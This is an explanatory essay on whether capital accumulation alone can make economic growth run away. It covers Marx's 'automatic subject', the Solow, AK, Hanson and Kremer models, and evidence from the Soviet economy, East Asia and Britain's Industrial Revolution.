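Marx's readers disagree about how literally to take the automatic subject. According to *Automatic subject* (Micaloni, 2024), the comparison between capital and a subject is now widely accepted in the critical literature. In one of the most influential versions, Postone points out that Marx describes capital in language that the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had used for *Geist*, the spirit or mind that creates history and finally comes to know itself. The Hungarian Marxist György Lukács had given *Geist*'s role to the working class, but Postone argues that Marx gave it to capital, a "blind" subject with no consciousness of itself.

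He doesn't mean that a hidden agent runs the economy. People create the structure by working and producing for exchange, and it then constrains all of them, including owners. Postone insists that this domination is real. He also calls capitalist growth "runaway", by which he means that nobody controls it. He gives no rate, so even the steady 10% growth in Marx's example would count as runaway in this sense.

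Others emphasize that value only appears to move itself. Bonefeld, in *Critical Theory and the Critique of Political Economy*, argues that the economic things that seem to move themselves are social relations between people. Robert Kurz, in *Domination without a subject (part two)*, treats Marx's phrase as a metaphor, since value is not an autonomous being with its own consciousness. Peter Hudis, in *Death of the Death of the Subject*, objects that Postone treats the worker as part of capital and so leaves nobody who could oppose it from outside.

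Marx's text partly supports these critics. He introduces self-expanding value as something that "presents itself" in circulation, then explains its growth by what happens to wage workers in production. But the pressure behind the appearance remains, because a mill owner who understands this explanation must still match the costs of competing mills.

All these readers still treat labour as part of the process, whereas Land drops it. He keeps Marx's reversal of means and ends, but follows Böhm-Bawerk, one of the best-known critics of Marx's theory of value, in giving wage labour no special status as the source of the surplus.

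Full automation brings the two theories into direct conflict. Suppose that robots run the corn farms and turn 65 tonnes of corn, including what is needed to maintain the robots, into 100 tonnes without any workers. In Marx's terms, v and s are both zero. Nobody adds new value, so there is no surplus value and none of the profit that defined capital. In Land's terms, capital is now free because the machines no longer depend on people.

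The farms still produce 35 tonnes more than they use. Nothing in Marx's theory of value physically prevents their owners from planting this whole surplus and harvesting more the next year. Economists' models of full automation, which measure output rather than labour time, allow for this. Marx would deny that such an economy was still capitalist. He hoped people would use the abundance to free themselves from work, whereas Land expects it to go into more machines.

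## Can an economy run away just by accumulating capital?

Robot farms could replant their whole surplus every year because they would need no workers. Real machines have always needed people to run them, and economists' standard model of accumulation assumes that they do. In this model, an economy that only adds machines grows for a while and then stops growing.

Robert Solow published the model in 1956 in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. He was answering an older theory in which every machine needs a fixed crew, and he instead allowed firms to vary the mix of machines and workers. The Australian economist Trevor Swan published the same basic model that year. *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2009) quotes a speech in which Solow later reminded his audience of this.

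### The Solow model

Suppose output is K^αL^(1−α), where K is capital, L is the number of workers and α is a number between 0 and 1. The economy invests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year. The capital stock then changes at the rate

dK/dt = sK^αL^(1−α) − δK

A 1% rise in capital raises output by α%. Economists often set α near one-third, because in a competitive economy it equals the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. At that value, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%.

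With a constant workforce, dividing by L gives an equation for capital per worker, k:

dk/dt = sk^α − δk

If α is one-third, investment rises with the cube root of capital, while depreciation rises in direct proportion to it. The table shows what happens when the economy invests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year.

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Investment | Depreciation | Growth of capital |
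|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25% |
| 11.18 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.35 | −2.2% |

Growth stops when investment, sk^α, equals depreciation, δk. Solving for k gives (s/δ)^(1/(1−α)), so output per worker is (s/δ)^(α/(1−α)). Here s/δ is 5 and the exponent α/(1−α) is 1/2, so output per worker settles at √5, about 2.24. An economy that starts with more capital than the steady-state level shrinks back to it. The growth exponent p is 1/3 for investment and 1 for depreciation, so depreciation always catches up with investment as capital grows.

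Doubling the saving rate to 50% eventually raises output per worker by 41%, to the square root of 10, or about 3.16. Growth jumps from zero to 1.7% a year, falls to about 0.6% after two decades and then fades back toward zero, so the gain happens once and long-run growth doesn't change. The extra saving doesn't make people better off in this example, because they end up consuming 1.58 units each instead of 1.68.

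Growth can continue if technology improves. Suppose better methods raise the output from given inputs by 1% a year. Output per worker then grows by 1.5% a year in the long run, because some of the extra output is invested in more capital. Accumulation makes growth 50% faster, but growth eventually stops if methods stop improving.

### When accumulation alone keeps growth going

The result depends on diminishing returns to capital. If α is exactly 1, the returns don't diminish and labour drops out of the equation. Economists call this the AK model, because output is A times K, where A is a constant. Capital then grows exponentially for ever at the rate sA − δ. If A is 0.4 and δ is 5% a year, an economy that saves a quarter of its output grows by 5% a year, and one that saves half grows by 15%.

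The assumption looks wrong for ordinary machines, since a second laptop adds less to an office worker's output than the first. It's more plausible if "capital" also includes skills and the results of research, and growth theorists usually defend it that way. An exponent slightly below 1 can still make a large difference. With α = 0.9 and the original saving rate, output per worker still levels off, but at about 2,000,000 instead of 2.24.

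An economy with idle workers can also behave like the AK model for a time. In the fixed-crew theory that Solow criticised, capital grows at a steady rate as long as there are spare workers to run each new machine. Once everyone has a job, further machines stand idle.

The mathematician John von Neumann described a purer capital loop in 1937. In his model, goods are the only inputs to making goods, since he counts workers as the food and other necessities they consume, and all the surplus goes back into production. The robot corn farms, which turn 65 tonnes into 100, could grow by at most 54% a year. An economy with many goods also has a single maximum growth rate, which depends on how much of each good it takes to make the others. That rate is finite and stays constant as long as the techniques don't change, so even this economy grows only exponentially.

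Hyperbolic growth requires α above 1, so that doubling capital alone more than doubles output. With α = 1.1, the saving and depreciation rates used above, and one unit of capital per worker at the start, the formula reaches infinity after about 45 years. But an α above 1 also gives labour a negative exponent in this equation, so hiring more workers would reduce output. A sensible version has to drop Solow's assumption that doubling both capital and labour exactly doubles output. There is no obvious reason why machines alone would produce such strongly increasing returns, but ideas might, because firms can share them.

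The remaining exception depends on how easily machines can replace workers. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms raise their capital per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In the model above it equals 1. If it is below 1, output per worker has a limit, however much people save. If it is above 1, capital can increasingly replace labour, and accumulation may never stop.

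Solow worked out a case of this kind in 1956, with an elasticity of 2. Output is (a√K + √L)², where a measures how productive capital is. As capital per worker rises, output per unit of capital falls towards a² rather than zero. With the same saving and depreciation rates as before and a = 0.5, growth slows towards 1.25% a year. With a = 0.4, investment eventually only covers depreciation, and output per worker settles at about 90. For growth to continue, capital must therefore be productive enough on its own to cover its depreciation, as well as easy to substitute for labour. When growth does continue, it is exponential, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. The economist William Nordhaus later based tests for an economic singularity on easy substitution.

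### Hanson's slow and fast modes

Solow fixes the saving rate and doesn't ask whether people would want to save that much. Robin Hanson's 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* takes up that question by treating growth as the result of the supply of and demand for investment capital. Hanson uses a relative of the AK model in which capital includes skills and research, so he doesn't assume that diminishing returns to machines stop growth.

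Savers supply capital. They want a return of about 3% a year to make up for waiting, plus one percentage point for each point of annual growth in their consumption, since people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. Demand for capital comes from investment projects. Savers fund the best projects first, so the return on the worst project they fund sets the market rate.

Investors also receive only a fraction i of the total return, because others can copy an invention without paying for it. Combining Hanson's equations, with his standard value for aversion to risk, gives the growth rate of the whole economy:

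total growth = s(p − n) / (i − s)

Here s is the share of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, p is the 3% discount rate, and n is population growth. Hanson assumes i is 0.5. With his figures for 1995, when population grew by 1.4% a year, an s of 0.34 gives total growth of 3.4%. Raising s to 0.45 gives 14%, and raising it to 0.49 gives 78%.

His two modes follow from those numbers. When s is well below i, human impatience holds the market return near its usual level, and better technology mostly raises the share of capital that people invest. Even a spectacular invention barely changes growth in this slow mode, because rival firms race to exploit it as soon as they expect an ordinary return, which uses up any excess return. In the fast mode, s is close to its limit, so returns and growth depend on technology and can become very high.

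To push the economy into the fast mode, a technology would have to raise the return on the worst project that anyone funds, so it would have to improve nearly every kind of capital. Hanson points out that free electricity generation would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity goes to delivery. He thought that no single technology was likely to bring about the fast mode quickly, but that many technologies together might by about 2150.

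The date is the weakest part of the essay. Hanson estimated that s had risen from 34% of its limit in 1825 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, and extended the trend to 100%. But he used the model itself to calculate those percentages from growth rates, so they aren't independent evidence that saving was rising. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in a published comment that the trend rested on only three reliable points, and that people might have saved more because life had become less risky. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was problematic and said he didn't expect better data to support it. The conditions for fast growth don't depend on the date, and they make capital-driven take-off a more definite proposal than in Land's essays.

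### The Soviet Union

Soviet planners pushed accumulation further than almost anyone else. They raised investment from 8% of output in 1928 to over 20% in the mid-1930s, and it had reached 35% by 1989. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, reproduces these average growth rates, in per cent a year:

| Period | Output | Capital | Labour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
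| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Capital grew faster than output in every period, and the gap widened after 1970. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, but so could bad management or a slowdown in technology. The productivity column can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because economists calculated it by assuming that the elasticity of substitution is 1.

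In 1970 Martin Weitzman estimated the Soviet elasticity at 0.403. To test whether this could explain the slowdown, Allen put Weitzman's estimate into a Solow model, along with actual investment rates and population. The simulated economy grew quickly while it had surplus labour and then slowed. Its output per head in 1989 was within 10% of the real figure. With an elasticity of 1, simulated growth did not stagnate.

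Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, reached a similar conclusion. They compared countries from 1960 to 1989 and found that Soviet growth was the worst in the world, given how much the country invested in capital and education. They also fitted a production function, an equation linking output to inputs, to Soviet data for 1950–87. According to Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, the fit gave an elasticity of substitution of 0.37 and steady technical progress of about 1.1% a year. On these figures, extra capital added less and less to output even though technology kept improving at the same pace.

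Thirteen years later the econometrician Brendan Beare showed, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, that the equation mistakenly made the level of technology jump at the start of each decade, when only its growth rate should have changed. In Saul's summary, the correction raises the elasticity to 0.75, with much more uncertainty, and technical progress falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to −0.14% in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in their *Reply to Brendan Beare*, but a modified version of their model still gave a low elasticity. The estimate also depends on the data. It rose from 0.37 to 0.69 when Saul replaced the CIA's figures for output and labour with those of the Conference Board, a business research group.

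Allen thinks the low elasticity is an illusion. Estimating it this way requires assuming that firms use their capital sensibly, but Soviet planners spent enormous sums refitting old factories and replacing exhausted mines with new ones in Siberia. In iron and steel, capital grew by 55% and employment by 9% between 1975 and 1985, yet output rose by only 10%. Japan raised its investment rate just as far, to 38% in 1989, and its output per head rose from two-thirds of the Soviet level in 1950 to two and a half times the Soviet level in 1989. Kukić (2023), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, also blames a fall in the efficiency of capital, especially structures, and suggests that many buildings stood unfinished and idle.

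Other estimates also cast doubt on treating an elasticity of 0.4 as a fact about machines. Bairam (1991), in *Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Progress and Returns to Scale*, found that a function with an elasticity of 1 fit four of the five branches of Soviet industry he studied. The blog Nintil describes a 1985 study by Robert Whitesell that found elasticities of about 1 in Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Yugoslavia, but not in the Soviet Union.

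The Soviet record is good evidence that a high investment rate can't sustain fast growth by itself. It's hard to tell from the aggregate figures why growth slowed, since diminishing returns, fading technical progress and wasted investment are all consistent with them. The record is also weak evidence about Land's loop, in which competition selects the investments, because Soviet planners chose where to invest and could keep funding an unprofitable steelworks.

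### East Asia

Market economies are a better comparison. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) examined Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where output per head had grown by 6% to 7% a year for a quarter of a century. He used growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of each input by its share of income and attributes the remaining output growth to total factor productivity. He sorted capital into five types and workers by sex, age and education, so that a graduate counted for more than an unskilled worker.

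He published the final results in 1995. Felipe and McCombie (2023), in *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*, a critical survey of the dispute, give them as follows, in percentage points a year:

| Economy | From capital | From labour | From productivity | Total output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 8.7 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
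| Taiwan, 1963–90 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 7.3 |

Only Singapore seems to have grown mainly through capital. In South Korea and Taiwan, labour contributed more than capital. Much of the growth in inputs also could not continue indefinitely. Young reports that the share of Singapore's population in work rose from 27% to 51%, which can't nearly double again, and that investment rose from 11% of output in 1960 to 47% in 1984.

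Paul Krugman made the findings famous in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), which compared East Asia to the Soviet Union and argued that growth through ever more inputs would run into diminishing returns in East Asia too. Growth in the four economies did slow later, as the Solow model implies, but none of them stagnated as the Soviet Union had. Easterly and Fischer had already found that capital had risen relative to output as much in Japan and South Korea as in the Soviet Union. If so, reliance on capital can't by itself explain why only the Soviet Union stagnated among the three.

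Economists then argued over the productivity figures. Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau, who estimated a production function instead of using income shares, had put productivity growth at zero in all four economies, while the World Bank had found it high by international standards. Richard Nelson and Howard Pack offered a reason why the usual method might understate it. If machines cannot easily replace workers, a rapid build-up of machines should reduce capital's share of income, but labour-saving technology can hold the share up. An economist using income shares then credits capital with growth that came from technology. For example, if capital grows by 12% a year and labour by 5%, using a capital share of 50% when the proper share is 40% understates productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year.

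Felipe and McCombie object more fundamentally that accumulation itself depends on technology. Even if inputs account for three-quarters of growth, an economy without technical progress would not necessarily have grown three-quarters as fast, because firms would have had less reason to invest. The Solow model supports this objection. In the example where technology improves by 1% a year, output and capital per worker both grow by 1.5%. Growth accounting attributes a third of that growth to capital, but all of the growth would stop if technology stopped improving. Young's table therefore shows how much capital grew alongside output, but not how much output would have grown from capital accumulation alone.

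### How easily has capital replaced labour?

Accumulation can sustain growth by itself if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and capital is productive enough. Economists disagree about whether it has ever been that high. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) estimated it at about 1.25 by comparing countries where investment goods had become cheaper at different rates. Sebastian Gechert, Tomas Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which averaged 0.9. After correcting for publication bias and flaws in method, they put the figure at about 0.3.

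The elasticity may also change over time. Pereira, in *Empirical Essays on the Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Change, and Economic Growth*, found that it did, and that it differed from 1, using about a century of data each for Japan, Britain and the United States. All these estimates come from economies in which machines could do only part of the work, so they are a weak guide to full automation. They do suggest that something besides accumulating machines kept past growth going.

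## Did the Industrial Revolution improve its own means of improvement?

Better technology is the obvious explanation for why past growth continued. Britain's Industrial Revolution, which historians often date to 1760–1830, is a test of whether technology also contributed to its own improvement. Two of its technologies helped produce themselves. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools, which cut and shape metal, made parts for other machine tools.

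### Coal and steam

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and condensed it with cold water. Atmospheric pressure then pushed a piston into the vacuum, which worked a pump. According to the economic historian Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2010), an early version burned 44 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Such an engine paid only where coal was very cheap. Coal mines suited it best, because it could burn refuse that the owners couldn't sell. Pumping water out of the mines let them yield more coal, which could fuel more engines.

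Engineers who ran and studied steam engines cut their coal consumption to 3 pounds per horsepower-hour by 1847, and steam power became profitable far from the coalfields. Railways extended the feedback loop from 1830, since locomotives burned coal, ran on rails made of iron smelted with coal-based coke, and hauled both coal and iron.

Much of what drove this circuit came from outside it. The idea behind the steam engine came from Italian, German and French scientists who had studied the weight of the atmosphere. Demand for coal came first from London, whose growth had made firewood and charcoal expensive. Energy figures in *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) show coal use in England and Wales rising twelvefold between 1560 and 1700, before Newcomen built his steam engine. Cheap coal encouraged people to use steam engines, but some of the largest fuel savings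 came from the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive and people had more reason to improve the engines.

The feedback loop did amplify, though at a fairly steady rate. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year in 1760–1800, 3.9% in 1800–30, 4.2% in 1830–50, 5.2% in 1850–70 and 3.9% in 1870–1910. A growth exponent close to 1 would produce roughly this pattern. Steam started from such a small base that it did not match water power until 1830, when each stood at 160,000 horsepower.

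### Machine tools

In the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's improved steam engine. One of the first Watt engines then blew air into Wilkinson's own blast furnace. Marx had this kind of feedback in mind when he wrote about machines that build machines.

A machine tool normally passes its own errors on to whatever it makes, so using machine tools to build better ones requires some way to gain accuracy. In 1840 the engineer Joseph Whitworth publicised one method, in which workers scraped three metal plates until every pair fitted together. Two plates can fit if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all fit one another only if they are flat. The flat plates then served as a standard for building more accurate machines, which spread the accuracy that skilled workers had achieved with this procedure.

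*Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) explains how the feedback came to include more industries in the United States. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all had to drill, mill and grind metal, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next. In 1862, for example, Joseph Brown designed a milling machine to cut the spiral grooves in drills that a gunmaker needed to make muskets. The machine was also useful in many other trades, including toolmaking. *Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019) describes the result as a pool of knowledge in a competitive industry that supplies others, and applies the idea to computing.

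Here too, the feedback loop drew on outside demand and skills. Allen traces part of Britain's engineering ability to watchmaking, which had grown after the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens tried to build a clock accurate enough to find longitude at sea. By the eighteenth century, machines cut small metal gears cheaply and precisely. Richard Arkwright employed clockmakers for five years to design the gearing of his cotton-spinning machine.

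### How much did the British economy speed up?

Historians once believed that these inventions produced a sudden take-off. Charles Feinstein estimated in 1981 that output grew by 2.7% a year in 1801–30 and total factor productivity by 1.3%. In 1992 Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley defended a much lower estimate, because the older figures relied on an unsuitable price index. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, revised the accounts again with newer data. The last two columns divide growth in output per hour between extra capital per hour and productivity. All figures are in per cent a year:

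| Period | Total output | Output per hour | From capital per hour | From productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1760–80 | 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1800–30 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1830–56 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 1856–73 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 0.72 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Productivity growth in 1800–30 was about a seventh of Feinstein's estimate. Total output grew 1.62% a year, of which extra hours of work account for 0.80 percentage points, capital for 0.64 and productivity for 0.19. Most of the new capital equipped additional workers. Crafts warns that the figures for hours are not very reliable, and one alternative series implies that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800.

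Growth was slow at first because the famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. Steam engines and railways together added 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–30, but 0.38 in 1850–70. A sector that grows by 4% or 5% a year adds little to national growth until it is large. Steam's biggest contribution therefore came about a century after Watt patented his engine in 1769. Steam also did little to prompt other inventions before 1850, since people had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power.

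Bouscasse and colleagues think standard growth accounting misses a change in the role of land. Before steam, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed land to grow food or trees, so adding workers and machines to a fixed amount of land brought sharply diminishing returns. They estimate that a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but only 0.29% by 1860. On those figures, doubling capital and labour on the same land would have raised output by 38% before 1760 and 64% by 1860.

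Estimates from the same data put productivity growth in the early nineteenth century at about 5% a decade with this change included and 16% without it. Coal may therefore have mattered more as a way around a limit that had held back everything else than as half of a feedback loop with steam.

### Did capital drive invention or follow it?

Allen argues that Britons invented machines because their wages were high and their coal was cheap. Labourers in north-western Europe earned about four times the cost of bare subsistence, while those in much of Asia and southern Europe earned barely enough to subsist. A machine that replaced workers with capital and coal could therefore be profitable in Britain but lose money elsewhere. The spinning jenny let one woman spin several threads at once. Over 20,000 jennies were at work in Britain in 1787, compared with 900 in France in 1790.

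On this account, a trade boom that began in the seventeenth century enlarged London and raised wages, which gave inventors a reason to develop labour-saving machines. Large-scale investment in those machines followed. This is the closest historical match to Land's circuit of commerce and industry, but the first cycle took more than a century and depended partly on an overseas empire.

High wages can't be the whole explanation, because wages were also high in the late Middle Ages and no industrial revolution followed. Allen adds that by the eighteenth century more people could read and calculate, and scientists had made the discoveries behind the steam engine. Pseudoerasmus (2016), a blogger who otherwise admires Allen's work, is sceptical of the theory in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*. One common objection is that British workers may have earned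 more because they produced more, in which case their labour was not expensive relative to its output. The jenny figures also show where a machine was profitable once it existed, which is weaker evidence about why anyone invented it.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr treats knowledge as the main driver of the Industrial Revolution. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to do things. Before the eighteenth century, craftsmen often found techniques that worked without knowing why, so improvements soon ran out. Mokyr argues that an "Industrial Enlightenment" then spread the belief that people should use science to improve production, and that books, lectures and learned societies made knowledge easier to find. As a result, each kind of knowledge could help advance the other.

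Engineers built working steam engines long before anyone had a good theory of heat. Crafts notes that after 1850 the theory explained why high-pressure engines saved fuel, and engineers put much more effort into them. In Mokyr's account, capital mostly follows invention, because people must know how to build a machine before they can invest in it.

Allen's account better explains why the machines were profitable in Britain first, since the science was European rather than specifically British, while Mokyr's better explains why improvement continued after the first machines. A growing stock of capital is not the original cause of invention in either account.

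### How economists modelled the loop

The American economist Allyn Young (not the Young who studied East Asia) described a loop that could operate even without new scientific discoveries. *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (Young, 1928) begins with Adam Smith's theorem that the division of labour depends on the size of the market. Nobody would make a hammer to drive a single nail, but specialised tools are worth making when there are many nails to drive. The size of the market depends in turn on what people can afford, and so on how much they produce. Specialisation raises output, which enlarges the market and makes more specialisation worthwhile.

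Young called such change cumulative but gave no reason why it should accelerate. He expected it to take time because people must learn new trades and accumulate capital. He also expected it to stop where demand no longer responds or returns no longer increase.

In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), Kenneth Arrow called projections of technical progress from past trends "a confession of ignorance" and looked for a cause. Aircraft makers had found that the labour needed for each airframe fell by about a fifth whenever the total number built doubled. Arrow proposed that experience grows with total past investment and makes each new generation of machines more productive.

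Groth (2015), in *Lecture notes in Economic Growth*, sets out a common simplification in which learning depends on the existing capital stock and benefits every firm. Suppose that a 1% rise in the whole economy's capital makes all workers φ% more effective. The Solow model's output equation then becomes

Y = K^α(K^φL)^(1−α) = K^(α+φ(1−α))L^(1−α)

A single firm that adds machines still faces diminishing returns, because its own investment hardly changes what everyone knows. When all firms invest, each also gains from what the others learn. If α is one-third and the workforce stays constant, the results are:

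| Learning φ | One firm doubles its capital | All firms double their capital | Growth from accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its output rises 26% | Total output rises 26% | Fades and stops |
| 0.5 | Its output rises 26% | Total output rises 59% | Stops at a higher level |
| 1 | Its output rises 26% | Total output rises 100% | Can continue at a steady rate |
| 1.5 | Its output rises 26% | Total output rises 152% | Can become hyperbolic |

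In the last row, capital has an exponent of 4/3, yet extra workers still raise output. Shared learning thus avoids the problem in the Solow model, where a capital exponent above 1 meant that extra workers reduced output. Arrow assumed weaker learning, with φ below 1, so output per person grows only if the population does. With φ at 0.5 and population growth of 1% a year, output per person also grows by 1% a year.

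In 1986 Paul Romer showed that shared knowledge could make growth speed up over time, up to a limit set by diminishing returns in research. In 1990 he treated ideas as designs that firms pay people to invent. A company that builds a second identical factory needs more machines and workers, but it can use the same design. Doubling machines and workers therefore doubles output. If the stock of ideas doubles too, output more than doubles, rising to about 3.2 times its old level if ideas make workers more effective and α is one-third.

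Romer's 1990 model produces steady growth because it assumes that a fixed number of researchers increases the stock of ideas by a constant percentage each year. This means that the exponent on the existing stock of ideas, in the equation for new ideas, is exactly 1. If ideas get harder to find, the same number of researchers adds a smaller percentage each year.

The British figures allow a rough test of learning from investment. Suppose all measured productivity growth came from capital growth in the same period. Capital's total exponent would then be its income share plus the ratio of productivity growth to capital growth. For 1800–30 this gives 0.40 + 0.19/1.59, or 0.52. The highest value is 0.91, for 1856–73. Every value also stays below 1 if productivity growth is matched with capital growth in the previous period, to allow for slow learning. So on these figures, accumulation and the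 learning it produced were not enough to make British growth run away. The test leaves out population growth and new ideas that build on older ones.

### Investment manias

As in Hanson's model, inventors collect only part of the value of their ideas. *Kindleberger Cycles* (Morck, 2021) puts the return on corporate research at 10% to 15% for the firm that does it, while one study Morck uses finds returns of 60% to 80% for society. Firms therefore do too little research. Morck argues that stock-market manias partly correct this. Early investors in a new technology make large profits, others imitate them, and rising share prices attract more money. The crash ruins many investors, but the canals, railways or power grids remain.

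Britain's railways fit the argument well. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year from 1830 to 1850, and a railway bubble burst in 1847. Crafts finds that railways contributed more to productivity growth in the two decades after 1850 than in the two before. But the bubble mainly paid for laying track with existing technology. Morck's evidence that bubbles increase research spending comes mostly from recent stock markets.

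Manias can also cost more than they return. If investors borrow heavily, a crash can damage banks and cut lending to sound firms. Estimates of the output lost in financial crises range from 2.4% to 20% of annual GDP. Property bubbles often follow technology bubbles and leave little useful knowledge behind. Morck acknowledges that economists have rarely compared the gains and losses. In one model he cites, technology bubbles do more good than harm when society's return exceeds the firm's by more than 2.5 times. The measured returns are well above that threshold, but they are averages for corporate research, and the extra projects that investors fund at the height of a mania may be much worse.

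## Has economic growth sped up smoothly or in jumps?

The British figures begin only in 1700. Rougher estimates for the whole world go back much further and leave little doubt that growth has sped up. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, as Roodman notes, while the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. Economists disagree about whether growth sped up smoothly or in jumps. In the hyperbolic-growth account, the Industrial Revolution was a steep stretch of one long curve, while in the growth-mode account it was a jump from one steady growth rate to a higher one.

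### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Biologists usually expect a population to grow more slowly as it fills its surroundings, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues argued in 1960 that a human population's growth rate can instead rise with its size. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at feeding and protecting itself.

The curve they fitted is roughly 180 billion people divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026. The formula did well for three decades. For 1990 it gave 4.9 billion people, when the actual population was 5.3 billion. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

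The formula then failed quickly. It gives 53 billion people for mid-2023, when the true figure was about 8.1 billion. The predicted date has now passed. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that the date, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster's group had a curve but no economic theory. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one by combining two older ideas. A larger population should produce more inventions, which everyone can then share. And, as Thomas Malthus had argued, population tends to grow until income falls back to a level at which families only replace themselves. The model has three steps:

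1. More people have more ideas. If each person is equally likely to invent something, the percentage growth rate of technology, A, is gN, where N is the population and g is research productivity per person.
2. Better technology feeds more people. Suppose land accounts for one-third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate. With a fixed amount of land, output is AN^(2/3) and income per person is A/N^(1/3). Population rises until income is back at its old level, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
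3. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology. Its percentage growth rate is 3gN, which gives dN/dt = 3gN².

The growth exponent is 2, so growth is hyperbolic. Capital has almost no role in this. Kremer says in a footnote that including capital does not substantially affect the analysis.

The exponent depends on how inventions build on one another. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to N^(2/3). The exponent for absolute growth then falls to 5/3, which is still high enough for a singularity.

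Kremer also considered whether technology might have driven its own growth, regardless of the number of people. To match the history of population, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen about eightfold. Nothing like that happened, which is a good reason to think that people were essential to the feedback loop.

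To test the model, Kremer used 37 estimates of world population and its growth since 1 million BCE. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year. Starting from the 1990 population, that slope implies that population would become infinite in about 2026, almost exactly von Foerster's date. The slope is less certain than this agreement suggests, because it more than doubled, to 1.11, when Kremer used only 11 evenly spaced observations.

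A strong correlation over the whole record can also hide what happened within it. Averaging Kremer's data over longer periods gives these growth rates:

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 CE | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1700 | 265 to 610 | 0.12% |
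| 1700–1900 | 610 to 1,625 | 0.49% |
| 1900–1990 | 1,625 to 5,333 | 1.32% |

The population was about four times as large in 1000–1700 CE as in the last thousand years BCE, so under Kremer's rule it should have grown about four times as fast, but it grew at the same rate. Most of the acceleration came in two periods, one after 5000 BCE, as farming spread, and the other after 1700.

### Regions cut off by the sea

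World population provides only one history to test the model against. To find others, Kremer looked at several inhabited regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago. Larger regions would have started with more people, so under the model their technology should have advanced faster.

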